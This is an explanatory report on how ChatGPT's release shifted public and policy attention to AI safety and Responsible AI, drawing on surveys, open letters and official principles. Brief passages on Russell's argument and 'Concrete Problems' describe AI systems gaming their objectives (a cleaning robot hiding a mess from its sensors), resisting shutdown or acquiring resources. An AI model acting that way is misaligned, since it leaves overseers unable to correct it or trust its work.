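# How the release of ChatGPT changed the standing of AI safety and Responsible AI in public policy

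## What changed after November 2022, and how attention can be measured

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Until then, mostly specialists had discussed AI safety and Responsible AI. A year later, heads of government were meeting to discuss them. How much of that change ChatGPT caused is less clear than the timing suggests, and the answer depends partly on what counts as attention.

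### The terms

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, often with attention to catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Existential risk is the risk of the gravest such harm, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Responsible AI is the set of practices by which organisations try to make their AI systems fair, transparent, private, accountable and safe, such as a bank checking its lending model for bias. It draws on AI ethics, the academic field that studies AI's social harms and the moral questions it raises, such as whether software should ever rank asylum claims.

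The word "safe" appears in both definitions, and the two fields overlap in practice. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas at home, for example, developers will have tried during training to prevent a useful answer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it again to give good responses, usually adding constraints against harmful or dangerous ones. Testers can check the result by trying to get the dangerous answer anyway. AI safety researchers and Responsible AI teams would run much the same test, though the researchers would call it a test for misuse and the Responsible AI teams would call it ordinary care for a product that the public will use.

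A hiring tool that scores women below equally qualified men is unfair even if nobody has misused it and the employer could switch it off at any time. That makes it a central case for Responsible AI and a marginal one for AI safety. An advanced system that its operators could no longer correct or shut down would be a central case for AI safety, even if it treated job applicants fairly. The labels "short-term" and "long-term", which journalists and researchers often use for these two kinds of problem, fit badly because AI safety also covers present-day problems, such as an AI system helping someone with a poison recipe.

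### From ChatGPT to the end of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a rival chatbot |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4, a more capable model; Anthropic introduces its chatbot Claude |
| 29 March 2023 | News spreads of an open letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton explains why he has left Google |
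| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract so many users so quickly. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the launch was so quiet that many employees did not notice it. Some of those who noticed placed bets on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, report that it had more than one million registered users by 5 December.

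The next figures are less certain. The investment bank UBS estimated 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank. For January it estimated 100 million monthly users, which would have made ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). That estimate used data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Willison distrusted it because Similarweb infers traffic partly from browser extensions, and preferred a New York Times figure of more than 30 million users after two months, which came from two people with knowledge of the numbers. Even at the lower figure, ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach its first 10 million users, a comparison that *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano) repeats from the Times article. By November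 2023, more than 100 million people were logging in each week, according to OpenAI's own data.

These numbers measure exposure to the product, not worry about it, and the early users were not a cross-section of the public. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80% of active users in the first few months had typically masculine first names, counting only names that people commonly associate with one gender.

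**The pause letter.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is dated 22 March, a week before most people heard of it. It asked every AI laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The letter also had a longer list of requests for policymakers, very few of which depended on a pause: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

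Fortune (2023) reported that the open letter had over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio had also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Two days later the organisers claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. They also admitted, in Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the letter had leaked before its embargo ended and that pranksters or people with worse motives had added false names. The early totals therefore deserve some caution, though nobody disputes the leading names. The count had reached 31,810 by August 2026.

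The letter received heavy press coverage. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, write that much media attention then turned to long-term risks and human extinction. They also describe the backlash from Timnit Gebru and her co-authors at the DAIR Institute, a research group, who replied that the harms worth attention were concrete and present. Gebru had a particular reason to object, because the letter's first footnote cites both a paper she co-wrote and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute answered that discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers were also "deeply concerning" and that one could work on both these problems and long-term risks. Researchers in general can do both, but it is less clear that newspapers and ministers can, because front-page space and ministers' time are limited.

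Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, left his job as a vice-president at Google. He wrote on Twitter that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". The German broadcaster DW, in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), reported that he worried about convincing fakes, lost jobs, malicious users, and machines that outgrow human control. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The Associated Press, in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023), called sounding alarms about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and explained that insiders' warnings drew particular attention. Hinton looked further back than ChatGPT's release,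 telling the New York Times to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and project the difference forwards.

**The Statement on AI Risk.** In contrast to the letter's long list, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy to sign because it neither proposed a law nor asked any laboratory to stop anything. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, together with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names.

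The organisers openly intended the sentence to change the agenda as well as to name a priority. The Center wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope that existential risk would move further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming eccentric.

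News outlets covered the statement prominently and emphasised the technology executives who had signed it. Some reporters noticed how little it contained. The Irish Times, in *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023), observed that the signatories had not clarified what might become extinct. DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Commentators elsewhere soon suspected that the statement was a public relations exercise, or an attempt by companies to shape the rules that would govern them.

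### Agendas and focusing events

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Zamith, in *Agenda Setting Theory*, considers this the essence of agenda-setting theory, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw set out in 1972. People who see many headlines about AI will probably come to regard it as important, but that doesn't determine whether they fear it or want to use it.

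Scholars distinguish three agendas. The media agenda consists of the issues that news organisations cover most, and the public agenda consists of the issues that people rank as most important. The policy agenda consists of the problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. These agendas can influence one another. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research showing that politicians and national media in Britain influenced each other, and an older Swedish finding that voters took their views on computers and robots from party representatives.

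In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of how a problem that experts have discussed for years can suddenly reach ministers. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop as separate streams, and a "window" for new policy opens when they come together. A problem often needs a push first, which Kingdon called a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his examples: a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", or a policymaker's own experience.

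Thomas Birkland later proposed a stricter definition, which DeLeo and colleagues use. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm, or reveals possible harm, to an identifiable place or community. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland's definition says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will focus attention. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19 did not meet the definition, because the pandemic built up slowly and experts had expected something like it.

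ChatGPT does not fully meet the criteria either. It was sudden for the public, and officials learned of it when everyone else did. But its release caused no disaster, and the harms people feared from it were spread across schools, offices and elections. Kingdon's looser idea suits it better. Unlike a reactor accident, ChatGPT was something a legislator could experience personally from a desk, by typing in a question and being unsettled by the answer. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about the chatbot, similarly calls the launch a focusing event that made AI tangible to a broad public. It also describes the launch as a "carefully staged" media event, which is hard to reconcile with the betting pool at OpenAI. Birkland (2018), however, has argued that Kingdon's original notion was too broad.

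Researchers also disagree about what the event was. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) includes both ChatGPT's launch and the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request) in the focusing event. An event defined this way lasts for months, so it is unclear when the period after it begins.

### Attention, concern, money and law

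AI safety can gain standing in the media, in Congress, with the public, in funding and in law, and each needs its own measure. DeLeo and colleagues measured the media agenda by counting New York Times stories on infectious diseases, and the congressional agenda by counting entries in the Congressional Record, which prints what members say on the floor. Neither count measures how worried people were, which requires surveys. Tracking funding requires budgets and grant records, and tracking law requires checking which bills passed and what they oblige anyone to do.

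An issue can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. School shootings in the United States bring intense attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues note, seldom lead to policy change. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Attention also tends to fade once people see what solutions would cost, a pattern that Anthony Downs named the issue-attention cycle in 1972. A government can also fund a new research body without imposing binding rules on any company.

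China published rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. It did so with hardly any public attention, and Tech Policy Press points out that few people outside specialist circles then understood the technology. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the reverse case, reviewing two years of work by groups concerned with the most capable models. These groups saw ChatGPT open a policy window and worked hard to use it, but Leicht judges that it was too small for what they wanted.

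The people who shape media debate about AI can differ from those who shape policy. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, and those about short-term risk increased more than those about long-term risk. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians wrote 14, and no politician made long-term risk a central argument. The sample is small and covers only one country. Politicians who write no opinion pieces may still be working on AI in committee, so newspapers alone offer rather little information about what Swedish politicians were doing.

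### Why before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate ChatGPT

Most of the evidence on ChatGPT's influence comes from researchers measuring something before and after the release and comparing the results. This method is weak because it has no comparison group that the release left unaffected, since by the spring of 2023 it would have been hard to find legislators anywhere who had never heard of ChatGPT.

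*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT, widely available image generators, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came between the two waves, and the Statement on AI Risk came out during the second. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls that AI companies also spent 2023 presenting themselves as worried about safety and "pro-regulation". A change in officials' answers could reflect any or all of these developments.

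We also cannot simply subtract the other causes, because ChatGPT may have caused some of them. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold and objected to a race among laboratories that ChatGPT had clearly sped up. The letter's influence belongs in ChatGPT's total if the letter would not have existed without ChatGPT, but not if the Future of Life Institute would have written something similar on seeing GPT-4. The apparent order of events can also be wrong. Bruinsma and colleagues illustrate the turn to long-term risk "since" the letter with examples that include a column by Ezra Klein and an article by Yuval Noah Harari, but their own footnotes date these to 12 and 24 March, before the letter made the news.

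Trends that were already under way also make it hard to isolate ChatGPT's effect. China, for example, was regulating generated media before ChatGPT was released, so comparing Chinese law in early 2022 and 2023 would wrongly attribute those rules to ChatGPT. Longer data series help because they show whether a measure was already rising before November 2022. Daily or weekly counts also help, since a jump in coverage in December 2022 points to a different cause than a jump at the end of March 2023. An official's written reasons may be better evidence still, though officials have their own motives for mentioning a famous product.

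## How AI safety research was regarded before ChatGPT: official documents and surveys of researchers

People had been working on AI safety for about two decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any judgement of ChatGPT's effect depends partly on how marginal they still were in 2022, because a concern that most researchers already shared would have needed less help from ChatGPT to reach ministers than one that experts ridiculed. There is evidence that most researchers shared the concern, and also that experts ridiculed it.

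### From essays to a research agenda

Much of the early writing came from outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's leading safety researchers credit his essays on self-improving machines with drawing them into the subject. (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder also funds a lot of AI safety work.) In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that popularised the field's best-known thought experiment, in which a powerful machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because its goal gives it no reason to stop.

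In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the worry about advanced AI in engineering terms. A designer gives a system an objective to maximise that leaves out some of what people care about. The system will often push those omitted things to extreme values if this raises its score even slightly. A capable enough system will also try to keep running and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) showed its respondents the passage in which Russell wrote, "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

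Specialists disagreed about whether concerns over superintelligent AI deserved attention. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They wrote that some people were concerned about superintelligent AI arriving within a few decades, while elsewhere the issues were "ignored or considered science fiction".

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), the meeting produced a research agenda and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016.

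"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei (later the head of Anthropic) and five colleagues published in June 2016, made AI safety look more like ordinary machine learning. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer, or cover a mess so that its sensors no longer detected it. The robot might also need more human feedback than anyone had time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in. Researchers could study all five problems in small experiments on existing systems. Amodei and his colleagues also argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, and cites the 2016 paper for the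 safety field's early focus on making systems do what people intend.

In January 2017, participants at a second conference, at Asilomar in California, agreed on 23 principles that several thousand AI researchers later signed. The principles covered privacy and transparency as well as strict controls on self-improving systems, so a researcher with no interest in superintelligence could comfortably sign them.

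Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so his study is partly an insider's account of the movement. He thought it had done well, and that activism in 2015 had helped to set the terms of the debate about ethical, safe and beneficial AI, which governments then translated into national principles and strategies. He gave two reasons. AI researchers were a fairly cohesive group of recognised experts who reached policymakers early, before positions were settled. They were also scarce and expensive, which gave them leverage over their employers. Google, for example, dropped a Pentagon contract in 2018 after about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it.

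But Belfield's "AI community" is much wider than AI safety. His list of new groups includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which worked on bias and corporate power, and he puts ethics and safety under one heading. His evidence shows that AI researchers as a whole had influence, but not how much of that influence belonged to those worried about loss of control. He expected the influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more political. But he added that sudden jumps in capability might keep posing new policy problems, and gave language models as one example.

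### Reasons for thinking that it could wait

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most famous dismissal of AI safety in 2015. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He was making an argument about timing, though people tend to repeat the remark as a joke about science fiction. Ng granted that overcrowding on Mars might one day be a serious problem, but thought that working on it was unproductive when nobody had yet set foot on the planet. He also thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the effect of automation on jobs, which governments could discuss at once.

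Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the comparison ignored how heavily companies were spending to build human-level AI. A closer parallel would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe. His argument holds if safety research can make progress before the dangerous systems exist, and "Concrete Problems" was an attempt to show that it could.

The White House reached a conclusion close to Ng's in October 2016. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of the National Science and Technology Council accepted the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". Its best reason was that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified.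 That meant dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and investing in research on the longer-term ones.

This is a good argument as long as the two officials would choose the same policies. It fails for a measure such as pausing the training of the most capable models, which anyone who thinks the danger is remote would have little reason to support.

Many machine-learning researchers shared Ng's view at the time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published in 2015 at either of two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people contacted responded (21%). Among the respondents who read Russell's argument, about 70% agreed that it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on that problem now was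 less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

Other official texts gave more weight to the distant risks. The American government's plan for AI research, published in the same month as the White House report, made safety and security one of its seven strategies and called for research on controlling systems that rewrite their own software. Britain's National AI Strategy went further in September 2021, stating that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad, human-level abilities whose goals conflict with people's. It also gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating how departments assessed long-term risks.

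The British sentence was published fourteen months before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot did not introduce ministers to the idea. But the sentence was a single one in a long document mostly about investment, skills and growth, and it placed no requirements on companies.

### Whether safety research deserved more priority

Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", a question that later surveys repeated. The five possible answers ranged from "much less" to "much more". They first defined AI safety research as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than at improving their capabilities. Their examples were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as specified),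 and policy research on maximising AI's public benefits.

Someone could answer "more" while thinking only of interpretability, so the result does not measure belief in existential risk. With that caution, just under half of respondents wanted more priority in 2016. (The original paper gives 48%, and later publications give 49%.)

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question between 16 September and 13 October 2019. They contacted 3,030 researchers, mostly authors at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. This time 68% wanted AI safety research to have more priority. However, the survey used a new definition of AI safety, as work that makes AI robust and trustworthy and gets it to do what its operators intend. Few machine learning researchers oppose making systems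 robust, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the new wording might explain some of the rise.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, went back to the original definition in 2022. It contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at the 2021 conferences and accepted responses from 12 June to 3 August, so the survey closed four months before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the next wave, which ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, covered six publication venues instead of two, and offered each participant $50. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) presents the three comparable waves side by side.

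| Dates | Survey | Responses | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| September–October 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 17% | 68% (different definition) |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | 68% |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Only some participants in each wave received this question: 167 in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. Sampling error alone gives the two-point rise from 2022 to 2023 a margin of about six percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a small fall or a rise of up to eight points. The 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022 is far too large to be sampling error. The strongest answer, "much more", also grew most over that period, from 14% to 33%.

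### What moved after ChatGPT and what had moved before

Expert opinion on this question therefore shifted before ChatGPT's release. If the 2019 result is even roughly comparable, most of the shift had happened three years before the release.

Researchers were comparing the priority they wanted for AI safety research with its current priority, and by October 2023 AI safety was receiving far more attention than in the summer of 2022, with Britain about to host a summit on it. The flat percentage rules out a large shift among doubters, but researchers who wanted "more" in both years may have wanted a higher absolute level in 2023.

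Answers about Russell's argument changed in a similar way. The share of respondents who considered it a very important problem, or among the most important in the field, rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, and was 54% in 2023. Agreement with Ng's objection also declined before ChatGPT. The share who thought work on the problem was less valuable than other work had fallen from 63% to 40% by 2022.

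The researchers surveyed were, if anything, slightly less worried about extinction in 2023, the year the Statement on AI Risk put it on front pages, than in 2022. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI (the survey's example was human extinction) fell from 48% to 38%. The average estimate fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016. Two more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment gave nearly the same results in both years, though only about 150 people answered each of them in 2022.

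Researchers' forecasts did change between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which researchers collectively gave this a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, based on the 2019 survey, which also suggests that forecasts had changed little until then. The 2023 sample included four extra publication venues, but respondents from the original two held very similar views to the rest. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their rivals all came out between the last two surveys, so their separate effects on the forecasts can't be identified from these data.

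The White House committee had relied partly on experts who thought general AI was decades away. In 2023 the typical forecast was still more than two decades off, so people who had given that distance as their main reason for inaction still had a case, though a weaker one than before.

All these surveys depend on who chose to answer. The 2016 team thanked the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford for support, and both had a stake in the subject. The invitations did not mention the survey's topic, which should have limited any tendency for people with strong views on safety to respond more often. Those who declined in 2016 had been in the field longer than those who answered (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations on average, though Katja Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. In the 2023 wave, seniority had little effect on how likely respondents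 thought an extremely bad outcome was. Grace, who leads the series, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run a fourth wave in 2024, with results "coming soon".

### How well the word "niche" fits

Before ChatGPT, AI safety is best described as niche in the sense that few people worked on it, rather than that other scientists thought poorly of it or that governments ignored it. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) called it "a nascent research community" and noted that it had no independent conference, although the main AI conferences regularly included workshops and panels on it. Researchers working on fairness in machine learning had held their own conference since 2017.

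Even the field's size depends on how AI safety is defined. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 15% of respondents chose the top point on a scale of familiarity with AI safety, "very familiar (worked on the topic)". That is a large share for a niche field, but many of these respondents were presumably thinking of robustness or reliability, which engineers had studied for years without joining an AI safety movement.

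The evidence on the field's prestige is mixed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had regarded alignment, and researchers focused on existential risk more broadly, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared suspicion of the field to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". In the 2022 survey, however, two-thirds of researchers wanted more safety research.

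Researchers could approve of AI safety as a topic without respecting the people best known for it. The field's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, put some scholars off. In 2022, 59% of surveyed researchers also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% did a year later.

Researchers generally wanted more safety research, but they did not put loss of control first. A 2019 survey asked them how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next decade. They gave some of their highest ratings to bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, data privacy and mass surveillance, and they rated the alignment of AI with human values as less important than the American public did. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about eleven worrying scenarios,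 and 86% of respondents thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful system with badly chosen goals ranked seventh, just below biased systems that make injustice worse.

The views of language-processing researchers, who worked on the technology behind ChatGPT, are perhaps the best test of whether AI safety was still disreputable in 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 of them in May and June of that year. All had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they made up about 5% of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field, and 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause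 a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too high a threshold, and would have agreed with a milder statement. Others rejected the premise, arguing that an AI system's "decisions" all result from people's choices about data, design and use. The sample was also unrepresentative. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of the professional association's members, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

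Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On general AI, both the guesses and the actual level of agreement were close to half. These researchers knew that their field was split, so someone who raised the subject in 2022 could expect some colleagues to agree and others to object.

The claim that governments ignored AI safety is the weakest of the three. The American and British texts are evidence against it. Belfield also counted contributions by AI researchers to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and described the researchers' access to senior decision-makers as good. Officials had responded to the more distant risks mostly by writing about them and commissioning research. No minister had yet had to choose between the researchers' advice and the wishes of an industry whose product millions of voters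 used every day.

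## How Responsible AI was regarded before ChatGPT: written principles and interviews with practitioners

Responsible AI had far more official backing than AI safety when OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than forty governments had endorsed principles for it, and several large technology companies employed people to apply such principles. But those employees often told researchers that they had little power over the products they examined.

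### Harms that had already happened

Advocates of Responsible AI could point to systems already in use. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scored defendants on how likely they were to reoffend. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with under a quarter of white defendants.

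The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a score meant the same thing for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Researchers soon proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both mean the same thing for each group and produce false alarms and missed reoffenders at the same rates in each. Courts using such a tool therefore had to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, because better programming could not settle the question.

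In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published "Gender Shades", a test of software that three companies sold for identifying the sex of a person in a photograph. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women. The US standards agency NIST found similar faults in face recognition software, which matches a photograph to a named person. Many of the 189 algorithms it tested in 2019 produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and black faces as for white ones. San Francisco had already banned its departments from using face recognition in May of that year.

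Bo and colleagues recount that AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contrasts how the two fields explain failure. AI safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, as Stuart Russell did, while AI ethics researchers look for inequalities that a system has absorbed from society. For example, if police patrol some districts more heavily, residents there will have longer arrest records, and software trained on arrest data will rate them as more dangerous.

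Researchers presented this work at two specialist conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society).

### Governments adopt principles

In June 2018, G7 leaders issued a "common vision" for AI at their summit in Charlevoix, Canada. That month, the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write ethical guidelines. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. It also drafted a checklist that developers could try out on their own systems. The guidelines were voluntary and largely did not address what the law already required.

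The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for AI on 22 May 2019. Its 36 members and six other countries agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent, robust and safe, and that people should be accountable for how it works. A month later, G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, endorsed a text drawn from these principles. Neither text was legally binding, but no statement about loss of control over AI had comparable support from governments.

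Canada and France also wanted a standing body. The Global Partnership on AI began work in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including the European Union, India and the United States, though the United States had at first stayed out. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported its experts. One of its four original working groups dealt with Responsible AI, and the others with data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The partnership could commission projects and publish advice, but it could not inspect or fine companies. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI.

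### What 84 sets of guidelines had in common

By 2019 companies, ministries and campaign groups had published so many statements of principles that it was hard to tell whether the documents agreed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected as many of them as they could to find out.

No database of AI principles existed, so the researchers searched in stages. They found 27 usable documents through four web pages that listed such principles. They then ran six Google searches, logged out and with their browsing history erased to avoid personalized results, and found 28 more by checking up to 200 results for each search. The references in these documents led to another 17, and the researchers added 12 while monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019. The collection therefore includes the European guidelines but not the OECD principles, which came out a month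 later.

Jobin and colleagues coded the texts by hand and grouped what they found into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No other principle appeared in more than half of the documents, and no principle appeared in all 84. Sustainability appeared in 14, and solidarity, which mostly concerned support for people who lose work to AI, appeared in 6.

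The documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Different documents held developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible for what AI does, and few defined responsibility. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions for transparency, while data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits. Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, larger and more varied datasets may make a system less biased, but collecting them can take away people's control over their own data.

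These counts measure how often a principle came up. That is a weak sign of commitment, because a passing reference to fairness counts the same as a detailed procedure for testing it. The counts also provide little evidence about most of the world. American and British organisations issued 34 of the documents, and no individual African or South American country issued any. The researchers could read only five languages, all of them European.

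Not all 84 documents belonged to Responsible AI. The collection includes the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter and a report on the malicious use of AI, and its category for avoiding harm includes references to safety and security. In 2019, the written principles of Responsible AI and AI safety shared much of their language.

### People who had to persuade their colleagues

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They found some participants by asking interviewees to recommend others. They excluded people who only did research because they wanted to hear from those whose work directly affected products. The participants included engineers, lawyers, product managers and human resources staff, and 21 were based in the United States.

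Eleven of them volunteered to work on Responsible AI on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most commonly, they described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of legal trouble. Some had learned to use this pressure by asking questions in meetings such as "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" Rakova and colleagues note that outside audits such as "Gender Shades" can also help people pressing for change within a company.

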